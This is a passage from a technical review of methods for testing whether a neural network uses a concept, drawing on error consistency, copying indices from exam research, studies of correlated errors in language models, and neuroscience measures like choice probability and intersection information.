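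Sunbul and Yormaz (2018), in *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters*, simulated students who copied a quarter of an 80-question exam. Omega usually detected the copying when the questions were difficult, but it could miss nearly all the copying when able students copied answers to easy questions. It also flagged up to 11% of honest pairs when both students were below average. Researchers have more wrong answers to compare when readers make many mistakes, but the baseline may also be less reliable for those readers.

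The bird researcher can't fit Wollack's model, because she would have to estimate parameters for 200 species on every photograph. She can use a simpler baseline that Wesolowsky proposed for exams in 2000. It is the share of students who chose each wrong option, among those who got the question wrong. Other networks can take the place of the students.

Suppose that on 40 photographs of webbed birds, the probe outputs "not webbed" and the network names the wrong species. On 22 of them, the species it names has no webbing. When the outside networks misname the same photographs, they choose a species without webbing 30% of the time. The expected number of matches is therefore 40 × 0.3 = 12, and omega is (22 − 12) / √(40 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 3.5, far more than luck would produce.

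If she had assumed that all wrong species were equally likely answers, she would have reached the opposite conclusion. For example, if 150 of the 199 wrong species have no webbing, she would have expected 30 matches, and the same 22 would have seemed to show that the network's answers tend not to match the probe's mistakes.

As with the difficulty correction, networks trained on photographs with the feet painted over are a better comparison than ordinary networks, which may rely on the feet too.

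### Language models that choose the same wrong option

Independently developed language models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to compare pairs of models, looking only at the questions both models got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | If chosen at random |
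|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The random rate is lower for HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on HuggingFace exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

Some pairs of models on Helm made nearly identical mistakes. Two models from Meta, one of which is apparently an extension of the other for images, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Agreement this high is reason to suspect copying, but an average of 60% needs a different explanation.

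Shared origin explains part of the matching. On HuggingFace, with the other measured factors held fixed, models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also matched more often. According to the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13.5 points more often on Helm. On estimation problems, however, Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish same-family pairs from other pairs by how similar their errors were.

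Similar training texts and tempting options, which the random rate does not account for, probably explain much of the rest. Errors in the answer key may also partly explain why accurate models match more. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, those errors could account for at most 5 of the 40 apparent mistakes that a model scoring 60% makes per 100 questions, but up to 5 of the 10 made by a model scoring 90%. On questions where the key is wrong, two good models will usually choose the same option because it is right.

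Kim and colleagues also replaced the answer key with one model's answers. This inflated the scores of less accurate models, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the judging model had given it too. Similarly, if a researcher takes her concept labels from a model, and that model makes the same mistake as the probe and the network, she will record both the probe and the network as correct.

Matches can also come from habits that have nothing to do with the question. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On these items, 51% of the confusions were wrong answers of "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of the whole set. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) identifies three models that each gave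 one answer letter in more than half of their replies. Two models with the same favourite letter will often match when both are wrong. Putting the options in a different order for each model or person removes matches caused by favourite letters, and a baseline that includes each one's favourite labels reduces matches caused by those labels.

Even a suitable random rate can mislead if the measure selects the most common wrong answer after the answers have been collected. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, reports the share of failing models that chose the most common of three wrong options. This share was above 0.50 even in Amharic, where the models' accuracy was close to chance. The paper compares it with 0.33, the value if the choices were spread perfectly evenly, but random choices rarely are. If ten models each pick one of three options at random, the most common option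 gets 49% of the choices on average, and with three models it gets 63%. The Amharic result may therefore contain much less real agreement than the comparison with 0.33 suggests.

### Items on which two cues disagree

The most informative items are those on which the concept and a rival cue lead to different answers. In ordinary photographs, an animal with a cat's outline also has a cat's fur, so a network that uses shape and one that uses texture usually give the same answer. Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on pictures that separate the two. They started with objects on a white background and used neural style transfer to give each one the texture of a different object.

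Given a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, a working shape probe outputs "cat". The network will also answer "cat" if it uses shape, or "elephant" if it uses texture. Its answer shows which cue dominates, but not whether the network uses the particular representation that the probe reads. To test that, the researcher needs pictures that the probe gets wrong, for example by outputting "dog" for the cat's outline.

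| What the network relies on | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| The representation of shape that the probe reads | Dog |
| Shape, represented in some other way | Cat |
| Texture | Elephant |

A difficult picture makes mistakes more likely, but difficulty alone doesn't obviously explain why the network would answer "dog" rather than "bear" or "truck".

Suppose the probe names a wrong shape on 100 of these pictures, and two networks answer as follows.

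| Network's answer | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's wrong shape | 45 | 5 |
| The texture | 20 | 80 |
| The true shape | 20 | 5 |
| Something else | 15 | 10 |

Network B shares more failures with the probe than network A does (95 compared with 80) because it gets the shape wrong on almost every picture. But network A's wrong answers match the probe's more often. If outside networks name the probe's wrong shape on 6% of these pictures, omega is about 16 for network A and −0.4 for network B, whose answers follow the texture instead.

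The 100 pictures must not include any on which the probe's wrong answer matches the texture. A probe trained on ordinary photographs may have learned to recognise elephant skin and classify it as an elephant shape. It would then share the answer "elephant" with network B, and the match would be evidence that the network uses texture. Training the probe on pictures in which shape and texture vary independently makes this less likely.

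Pictures like these are also unlike anything the network saw in training, so it may weigh the cues differently than it does on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues defend artificial stimuli by pointing out that neuroscientists used simple bars to learn how cells in the visual system respond. This is a good argument for using such pictures to find out which cues a network can rely on. The bird researcher would learn more about which cues the network relies on in ordinary use from photographs where the cues naturally conflict, such as a pheasant beside a pond or a duck on a lawn.

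### A human mistake in judging arguments

Conflict items can also test for a concept as people apply it, if people tend to make a particular mistake on them. A well-studied example is judging whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. Evans, Barston and Pollard reported in 1983 that people often judge an argument valid because they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect. The most influential explanation is that a fast, intuitive judgement competes with slower, deliberate reasoning.

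*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten language models for the same mistake. The test used 1,280 syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion), which covered all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic and were filled in with words such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half of the conclusions were plausible, meaning true in the real world, and about 42% of the arguments were valid.

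Validity and plausibility conflict in two of the four possible combinations. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false conclusion. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" is invalid but has a true conclusion. The table shows how often two of the models judged validity correctly on the test items, with and without writing out their reasoning first.

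| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B | With reasoning | Qwen3-14B | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues calculate the content effect by averaging two differences in accuracy. The first is how much higher accuracy is on valid arguments when the conclusion is plausible rather than implausible, and the second is how much higher it is on invalid arguments when the conclusion is implausible rather than plausible. The content effect is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if it determines every answer.

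Without written reasoning, both models show the effect, but in different ways. Qwen2.5-32B accepts about a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, which is the classic human mistake. Qwen3-14B accepts only 9% of them, and its effect comes mostly from rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions. The study didn't test people on these syllogisms, so it shows that the models are biased in the same direction as people, but not that they fail on the same arguments.

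To see how the models represent validity and plausibility, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations just before each answer. They computed a validity vector by taking the average activation for all arguments a model called valid and subtracting the average for all those it called invalid. They got a plausibility vector from a separate task, in which the model judged whether statements were true.

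In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64. The vectors for two control concepts were much less similar to the validity vector (−0.17 to 0.13). One control concept was whether a request is harmless, and the other was whether one word names a broader category than another. The second control used the same words as the syllogisms, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the similarity.

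Models whose two vectors were more similar also showed larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. But written reasoning greatly reduced the effect while the vectors stayed about equally similar, so their similarity can't be the whole explanation.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then steered the models by adding a vector to the activations at one layer, or subtracting it. In the late layers, the validity vector could reverse nearly all judgements of validity. The plausibility vector also reversed many of them, and the validity vector reversed judgements of plausibility. In the early layers, each vector had almost no effect, even on judgements of its own concept.

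This shows that the plausibility vector can change judgements of validity, possibly because the models confuse the two concepts. Alternatively, both vectors may partly represent a favourable verdict, since "valid" and "true" are both approving answers. The controls make this second explanation less likely but don't rule it out, because "harmless" and "broader category" are less similar in meaning to "valid" than "true" is. The vectors also can't show whether an independent probe shares the models' mistakes, because Bertolazzi and colleagues built them from the models' own answers.

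In a final experiment, the researchers tried to reduce the bias. They subtracted the average activations in the plausibility task from those in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the model's activations while it judged validity. They chose the layer where this best preserved accuracy and reduced the bias, and choosing it this way tends to make the results look better. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%.

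The model therefore still made almost as many mistakes, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was believable. Counting only right and wrong answers would have hidden most of this change. In Qwen3-14B, the effect of believability fell from 0.213 to 0.043, and the reported accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% matches the model's accuracy with written reasoning, so it may be a reporting error.

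The models may have learned the bias from human writing. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in the models' training texts also have true premises, which would link the two concepts. A model could then reproduce a typical human mistake without the two competing kinds of thinking that psychologists use to explain it in people.

### How often networks fail where people fail

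Most comparisons with people concern vision and use error consistency (kappa). The 2020 values for pictures with conflicting shape and texture (0.07 between ResNet-50 and people, 0.33 between people) are now out of date. Networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs didn't agree with people any better on these pictures. AlexNet, a network from 2012, reached 0.080 with people, and CORnet-S, designed to resemble the primate visual system, reached 0.066. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with each other.

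Networks have since become more accurate than people on many distorted images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that should be rare even among images collected from the web, such as covering a picture with patches of other pictures. Nineteen people sorted distorted images into 16 categories in 11,400 trials. They averaged 47.0% correct. The best person reached 55.2%, and the best network reached 67.5%.

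The agreement in errors remained modest. Li and colleagues report kappas between networks and people of 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. They conclude that the networks use different strategies from people, probably including background clues. Each image received only one human response, so the study has no kappa between people to serve as a ceiling for these values. The kappas pool distortions that ranged from very mild to nearly impossible, so differences in difficulty alone probably produced some of the agreement.

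*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) tested 45 models on four Gestalt tasks, which involve grouping and completing shapes. Only one task allows the models' errors to be compared with people's. In it, the models named objects from 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also classified. The average kappa between two people, which serves as the ceiling for the comparison, was 0.489, though individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812.

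People were right on 71.9% of the silhouettes, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Only four of those 34 reached the human ceiling: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). These values are uncertain because they come from 80 images, and the highest of 45 values is usually partly due to luck, but the best are still clearly in the human range.

Much of the apparent rise from 0.07 to 0.59 since 2020 comes from the change of test. ResNet-50 scored 0.315 on the silhouettes, more than four times its value on the conflict pictures. Silhouettes have no texture to mislead a network, and Athreya and Malladi also obtained ResNet-50's answers in a different way.

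Athreya and Malladi also counted how often a model gave the answer that most people gave. Subtracting this rate from the model's accuracy leaves a difference that depends only on the images most people got wrong: the share on which the model was right, minus the share on which it made people's most common mistake. SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, was right on 83.8% of the silhouettes and matched the usual human answer on 75.0%. On the images that most people got wrong, its right answers therefore outnumbered the common human mistakes by seven. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 77.5% and 81.2%, so the common human mistakes outnumbered the right answers by three.

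In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that the human answers used in such comparisons depend on how people see the images. They asked two-choice questions about 960 images. Their 153 participants saw an image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question before or after the image. Most participants worked online, and each question received four to nine online answers in each condition.

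| How people saw the image | Accuracy | Kappa of one person with the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms, question afterwards | 66.9% | 0.37 |
| 80 ms, question first | 68.7% | 0.39 |
| Own pace, question afterwards | 75.8% | 0.51 |
| Own pace, question first | 81.0% | 0.63 |

Kappa between the 20 models and people reached at most about 0.4. This is as high as the agreement between people who only glimpsed the image, but well below the 0.63 for people who could search it with the question in mind. Using only one of these levels of human agreement as the ceiling would hide this difference.

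Models that process the image and the question separately tended to fail on the same items as people who only glimpsed the images. Most models that process both together, and nearly all of the more accurate ones, failed more like people who viewed the images at their own pace. To check whether difficulty explained this, Kang and colleagues shuffled each model's right answers among items that people found about equally hard. Nine of the 14 models that process both together resembled the self-paced viewers more closely than the shuffled results would predict. For most of the others, accuracy and difficulty were enough to explain the pattern.

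Kang and colleagues' comparison of CLIP ViT-L/14 and LLaVA-1.5-13B is especially relevant to probes because both models use the same image encoder. CLIP compares the encoder's output with a text, while LLaVA passes it to a language model along with the question. CLIP's mistakes were closest to those of people who had only a glimpse, and LLaVA's to those of people who searched with the question in mind. The same encoder can therefore go with different patterns of mistakes. This may be because later stages use its output differently, but the models' differences in training and size could also explain it. Kang and colleagues caution that none of these similarities is evidence of a shared mechanism.

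The three studies with a human ceiling used different reference points, which affects how to read their values.

| Study | Items | Networks with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | 1,280 conflict pictures | 0.07 (ResNet-50) | 0.33, pairs |
| Athreya and Malladi | 80 silhouettes | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.49, pairs |
| Kang and colleagues | 960 questions | up to about 0.4 | 0.63, one person with a majority |

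A majority is usually less noisy than one person, which tends to raise the last ceiling. In Athreya and Malladi's data, a similar choice made almost no difference. Comparing each person with the average of the other nine gave 0.487 instead of 0.489.

### What low agreement with people implies

A network whose agreement with people is clearly below the human ceiling probably doesn't solve the task the way people do, but it may still use the concept. Suppose the bird network relies entirely on whether a bird's feet are webbed, and misreads the feet on 100 of 1,000 photographs because the webbing is too small for its image resolution. People misread the feet on a different 100, chosen independently, because they saw each photograph only briefly. A perfect probe of the network's representation then has a kappa of 1 with the network, while people have a kappa of about 0 with it.

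High agreement with people also isn't enough to show that the network uses the concept, because difficult photographs can produce the same agreement. So a comparison with people can't replace the comparison between the probe and the network. It is most useful for finding out which version of the concept the network uses.

The coot, which has lobed toes rather than webbed feet, is a natural test for the webbed-feet concept. The researcher could ask people to judge quickly whether the feet in coot photographs are webbed, then check whether the network calls the bird a duck more often when people answer "webbed". If this tendency is stronger than in networks trained without visible feet, the network's category may resemble the one people apply. If the network correctly treats all the coots as unwebbed, it may be using something closer to the textbook definition, or not using the feet at all.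 Only the probe's mistakes, and later an intervention, could help distinguish these last two possibilities.

The baseline for such a test has to match the kind of reader, human or model, whose answers it predicts. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared the wrong options that students and language models chose in reading tests. The rank correlation between the two groups' choices within a question averaged only 0.315, so each group's wrong answers would be a poor guide to the other's.

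## Ruling out other causes inside the network

A probe on layer ten reads the same activations as layer eleven, so any mistake the first ten layers make about a photograph reaches both the probe and the rest of the bird network. A separate network has only the photograph in common with the bird network, so it can't share a wrong representation that exists only inside the bird network.

Because the probe and the network use the same activations, they can make the same mistakes even after we correct for difficult inputs. The activations may have lost information that both need, the probe may be reading the network's decision instead of the concept, or both may rely on a correlated concept. Noise in the probe makes shared mistakes less common, which can hide a real dependence on the concept.

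### Information lost in earlier layers

Suppose an early layer blurs fine detail in 10% of the photographs, a flaw other networks don't share. In these photographs, the feet probe is wrong 60% of the time, and the network misnames the bird 50% of the time because the detail of the bill is lost. In the rest, the probe is wrong 10% of the time and the network 5%. The network never uses the feet, and within each group of photographs the two sets of mistakes are independent, yet kappa over all the photographs is 0.19. Estimating difficulty from other networks wouldn't help, because they don't blur these photographs.

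The researcher can find out where the failures arise by training a classifier for webbed feet outside the network, either on the photographs or on another network's activations. In this example, the outside classifier is as accurate on the blurred 10% as on the rest, so its kappa with the bird network is about zero, compared with 0.19 for the probe. This difference shows that something inside the bird network causes the joint mistakes, but it doesn't identify the cause. She should also match the outside classifier's accuracy to the probe's, for instance by training it on fewer photographs, because accuracy limits the kappa that each can reach.

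She can distinguish a general loss of detail from a wrong reading of the feet by training probes at layer ten for concepts unrelated to the species, such as whether there are thin twigs in the background. If a twig probe has the same error rates as the feet probe and its kappa with the network is also 0.19, the feet probe agrees with the network no more than a probe for an irrelevant concept does. But the unrelated concept has to depend on the same kind of detail as the feet. A probe for whether the bird faces left would work well on blurred photographs, and she would wrongly conclude from its low kappa that no information had been lost.

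A single twig probe is a poor measure of blur. Sorting the photographs by whether it was right removes only 18% of the covariance between the feet probe's mistakes and the network's. Counting the mistakes of ten such probes removes about 87%, if blur is the only thing their mistakes have in common. Even then, the twig probes would not detect a loss of detail confined to the lower part of the bird. If the feet and the colour of the legs were lost together while the twigs stayed sharp, a network that relied on leg colour rather than the feet would fail along with the feet probe.

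### Probes that read the decision

The researcher can measure kappa at every layer and train a second probe at each layer to predict which species the network will name. The second probe shows where the feet probe could begin to infer the feet from the species. If the feet probe already shares the network's mistakes at layer six, where the species is still hard to predict, it is probably not inferring the feet from the species. But layer six may already encode that the bird is some kind of duck, and the feet probe could infer the feet from that.

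If kappa rises only where the answer becomes predictable, the probe may be detecting the network's decision, or the network may compute the feet late and use them immediately. The arithmetic experiment by Sun and colleagues had this ambiguity because accuracy rose with depth in much the same way for the model's digit and the correct digit.

Another check is whether the probe has information that the network's output lacks. For each language model, Gorbett and colleagues took the half of the claims on which the model was most confident and compared how well the probe and the model's confidence ranked true claims above false ones. A probe that only repeated the model's confidence could not rank them better than that confidence did. On the Geometry of Truth dataset, logistic-regression probes passed this test for all 15 models. Mass-mean probes, whose direction is the difference between the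 average activations of the two classes, passed for 11. Gorbett and colleagues caution that the test measures ranking, while shared mistakes depend on where one draws the line between "true" and "false".

Comparing a probe with the model's final answers can give a different result from comparing it with the output margin, the difference between the scores of the possible answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of the probes' advantage over the models' answers was already present in this margin. The models' main error was applying the wrong threshold to it. A probe that looks better than the final answers may therefore add little to the scores used to produce them.

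For the bird network, suppose 100 photographs receive the answer "pheasant", and 20 of them show mallards. A probe that read only the answer would output "not webbed" for all 100. If the probe outputs "webbed" for 12 of the mallards and 4 of the pheasants, it must be reading something else as well. But the probe is right and the network is wrong on those 12 mallards, so the same photographs that show the probe isn't copying the answer also lower kappa. A probe that shared all 20 mistakes would look like a copy of the answer even if the network had answered "pheasant" because it missed the webbing, so accounting for the output can't show that a probe reads only the answer.

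### Correlated concepts

The network may also use a different concept that affects the probe. Suppose it identifies ducks only by their flat bills, and in 100 of 1,000 photographs it misnames the bird because it misrepresents the bill. The feet probe relies partly on the bill, so it is wrong on 70 of these photographs. It is also wrong on 90 of the other 900. Kappa between the network's mistakes and the probe's is 0.47, even though the network does not use the feet.

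A probe for bills would reveal this. If it is accurate enough to find the 100 photographs with misrepresented bills, the researcher can set them aside. The network makes no mistakes on the other 900, so it and the feet probe can't share any. If the network also used the feet, some shared mistakes would remain among those 900. A noisy bill probe would remove only part of the false agreement. If the network always misrepresents the bill and the feet together, the researcher would have no photographs in which only the feet are misrepresented, so she couldn't test whether the network uses them.

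The correlated feature can be much simpler than a bill. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared two probes on language models' written reasoning with a rule based on length, and the rule scored higher in all 20 runs. In another analysis, the paper predicted a probe's score from the length of the reasoning, the difficulty and source of the problem, and two features of the answer. It then kept only the part of the score that these didn't predict. The bird researcher can do the same with the bird's size, the background and the bill. She can only remove features she has measured, though. If the network computes one of them from the feet, removing it would also remove evidence that the network uses the concept.

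### Estimating the probe's noise

A weak agreement may only mean that the probe is noisy. If noise reverses the probe's answer with probability e, regardless of the photograph, the covariance between its mistakes and the network's is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The researcher can estimate e by training the probe repeatedly and measuring how often the resulting probes disagree, since two probes with independent noise disagree on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the photographs.

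In the earlier example with 100 photographs, noise reversed a fifth of the answers, and the covariance was 0.054. Two such probes would disagree on 32% of the photographs, which gives e = 0.2. Dividing 0.054 by 0.6 gives 0.09, the covariance for a noiseless probe. She could also take a majority vote of several probes. With nine such probes, noise would reverse the result on only about 2% of the photographs.

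The correction is unreliable for very noisy probes. When e is 0.4, two probes disagree on 48% of the photographs, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The researcher would also have to divide the covariance by 0.2, which multiplies any sampling error in it by five.

The noise can be high even when the probes have similar accuracy. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) trained ten linear probes in each setting and found that the standard deviation of their accuracy averaged only 0.02. But two probes that are each right on 80% of photographs can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40% of them, so the researcher has to compare their answers photograph by photograph. She should also train each probe on a different sample of photographs, because training on the same ones may produce nearly the same probe each time.

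Repeated probes can't reveal errors they all share, such as those caused by systematically wrong labels or by the probes' linear form. They may also all read a direction that the network doesn't use. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how concepts arise inside a network with mass-mean probes, because their directions are more causally involved in the outputs than those of logistic regression. It measures accuracy with a corrected direction instead. The probe that best predicts the label is therefore not always the best for detecting use, so it makes sense to report agreement for both kinds of probe.

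### Choice probability

Neuroscientists have the same problem when a neuron's activity correlates with an animal's decisions. In a common experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction by looking at one of two targets. When the motion is weak, the monkey's answers and the activity of its motion-sensitive neurons both vary, even when the dots are the same.

Choice probability measures how well the neuron's activity predicts the answer when the stimulus is fixed. It is the probability that the neuron fires more on a random trial with one answer than on a random trial with the other, so 0.5 means no relationship. Suppose a neuron fires 5, 8 and 9 times on three trials where the monkey answers "left", and 4, 6 and 7 times on three where it answers "right". The "left" trial has the higher count in seven of the nine left-right pairs, so the choice probability is 0.78.

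Holding the stimulus fixed removes the effect of difficult inputs, but many studies combine trials with different stimuli to get more data. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* points out that this assumes the part of a neuron's activity related to the choice can be separated from the part driven by the stimulus.

Neuroscientists first interpreted choice probability as evidence that noise in sensory neurons influences the decision. It can also arise when a decision made elsewhere feeds back to those neurons. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* adds that a neuron may show choice probability merely because it is connected to another neuron that receives the relevant signal. In the bird network, these three explanations correspond to use, decision reading and a correlated concept, respectively.

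The timing of a signal can help to distinguish an influence on the decision from feedback, much as changes across layers can for a probe. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* found early choice-related activity in visual area V2 of one monkey, which fits an influence on the decision. In V1, an earlier stage of visual processing, the time course suggested feedback.

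### Silencing an area that tracks choices

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested whether a high choice probability means that a brain area matters for the decision. They recorded from two areas in monkeys judging the direction of motion. The middle temporal area (MT) responds to visual motion, and activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) builds up as a monkey accumulates evidence for an eye movement. The researchers then injected a drug that temporarily silenced neurons in one area or the other, and confirmed the silencing with electrodes.

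| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

LIP tracked the choices much more closely, but silencing it had no measurable effect on the motion judgements. The silencing did affect a control task in which the monkeys could freely choose either of two targets, so the drug was working. Katz and colleagues suggest that the decision signals in LIP may come from feedback or extensive training.

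In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues dispute the conclusion that LIP plays no part. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as Katz and colleagues had. In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often. The bias faded over a few hundred trials even though the neurons stayed silent, presumably because other areas took over. Katz and colleagues had looked for such compensation and found no sign of it, but they may have silenced too few of the relevant neurons.

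The reply weakens the case against a causal role for LIP, but choice probability is still an unreliable measure of causal importance. MT's choice probability was barely above chance, yet silencing MT removed most of the monkeys' sensitivity.

A single area can also contain both causal and non-causal signals. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded local field potentials, electrical signals that reflect the activity of many neurons, in MT and another visual area, V4. These signals persist after a drug stops the local neurons from firing, because input from other areas continues. Silencing the neurons reduced the choice probability of the fastest oscillations from 0.521 to 0.501, which is chance level. For somewhat slower oscillations it hardly changed, from 0.526 to 0.521. Neurons that no longer fire can't influence the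 decision, so this remaining signal must have come from elsewhere.

The bird researcher could also compare the direction of her feet probe with that of a probe for the network's answer. If the two are at right angles, good predictions of the answer from that layer are not evidence that the network uses the feet. Zhao, Yates and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in monkeys in *Stimulus-choice (mis)alignment in primate area MT*. They identified the combination of neural activity that best represented the direction of motion, and found that much of the information about the monkey's choice lay in combinations at right angles to it. The choice information appeared slowly, which suggests feedback.

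### Intersection information

Choice probability doesn't show whether the activity that predicts the choice also represents the stimulus. An earlier proposal for testing this was to decode the stimulus from the neural activity on each trial and check whether the animal is right more often when the decoding is right. This is the argument from shared mistakes, with a decoder as the probe. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, object that the result depends on the decoder, which may work quite differently from the brain. They propose intersection information, a measure that needs no decoder.

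It builds on mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. Let S be the stimulus, R the neural response and C the choice. For the bird network, these would be the true label for the feet, the activations (or the probe's output) and the network's answer. Intersection information is the smaller of two quantities:

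- the information about the choice that either the stimulus or the response would provide on its own
- the information about the stimulus that either the response or the choice would provide on its own

In symbols, it is min{SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C})}, where SI stands for shared information.

The stimulus and the response can share information about the choice even when the response has nothing to do with the stimulus, so this shared information is not enough by itself. Suppose an animal licks whenever a tone sounds while an unrelated neuron is active, and at no other time. The tone and the neuron's activity each occur on a random half of trials. Each provides 0.31 bits about the licking, and Pica and colleagues' definition of shared information counts all of it as shared. But the neuron provides no information about the tone, so the other quantity, the information about the stimulus that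 the response and the choice share, is zero. The intersection information is therefore zero too.

A response can also carry information about both the stimulus and the choice without any intersection information. Suppose these four kinds of trial are equally common:

| Stimulus | Spikes | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | Left |
| Left | 1 | Right |
| Right | 2 | Left |
| Right | 3 | Right |

You can tell both the stimulus and the choice from the number of spikes, so the count carries one bit of information about each. But the stimulus and the choice carry no information about each other, since the animal goes left half of the time with either stimulus. Neither shared quantity can therefore be above zero.

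The same thing can happen in an animal that uses the stimulus. Suppose each sound is high or low and comes from the left or right, and the animal can lick one of four spouts. It picks the correct side but chooses between the upper and lower spouts at random. A neuron whose activity reflects only the pitch and the upper or lower choice carries one bit about the sound and one bit about the animal's choice. The intersection information is still zero, because the animal doesn't use the pitch and the upper or lower choice doesn't depend on the sound.

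### Why positive intersection information is not enough

Pica and colleagues state that zero intersection information rules out a response as a contributor to performance, but that the measure can't distinguish a response that causally transmits information from one that merely correlates with areas that do. A positive value is therefore much weaker evidence about whether the response contributes.

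Intersection information can be positive even when the probe and the network share no more mistakes than chance would produce. Suppose both answer "webbed" or "not webbed", both are 90% accurate and half of the birds have webbed feet. If their mistakes are independent, kappa is zero, but the intersection information is 0.32 bits because both are usually right. If they share every mistake, it rises to 0.53 bits. The bird researcher should therefore compare the observed value with the value after shuffling the network's answers among photographs with the same true label.

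This baseline changes how we read one of Pica and colleagues' own results, from 299 neurons in rats that distinguished textures with their whiskers. The rats were right 76.9% of the time. Precise spike timing and firing rate carried similar amounts of information about the texture, but intersection information was about 80% of this information for timing and 30% for rate.

If a response is weakly informative and the two textures are equally common, unrelated mistakes would produce about (2 × 0.769 − 1)² = 29%. The firing rate may therefore have had no link to the rats' choices beyond the one due to the texture itself, but the timing of firing clearly did.

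### What the MINT toolbox adds

Intersection information becomes difficult to estimate with many neurons, because the number of possible responses grows much faster than the number of trials. Estimates from few trials are also biased, and the error can be as large as the true value. *MINT* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2025) provides software that handles both problems. The software compresses a population's activity with a decoder, then calculates the intersection information from the decoder's output. It also includes six bias corrections and several kinds of shuffling for significance tests.

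The compression makes the method depend on a decoder again, which Pica and colleagues wanted to avoid. It also loses some information. For single neurons, direct estimates were about 20% higher than those made after compression.

Lorenz and colleagues applied the software to auditory cortex neurons from mice that distinguished tones. They estimated that about 23 neurons would be enough to account for the mice's accuracy based on stimulus information alone, but about 34 would be needed based on intersection information. Both figures are extrapolations, since each recording contained only 20 neurons.

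The toolbox also measures the angle between the direction that best separates stimuli and the one that best separates choices, and how much information about a particular feature passes from one area to another. A researcher could apply the second measure to layers instead of areas to check whether information about the feet in layer ten reaches later layers. Even if it did, that wouldn't show that the information affects the answer.

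### Error trials in mouse cortex

Goard, Pho and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices*, used mice's mistakes to tell whether neurons represent the stimulus or the choice. The mice had to lick after seeing one pattern of stripes but not after another. A neuron that represents the stimulus should respond the same way to the first pattern whether the mouse correctly licks or wrongly refrains, while a neuron that represents the choice should respond the same way whenever the mouse licks, whether or not licking is correct.

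| Correlation of responses | Primary visual cortex | Parietal cortex | Frontal motor cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same stimulus, different choice | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Same choice, different stimulus | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

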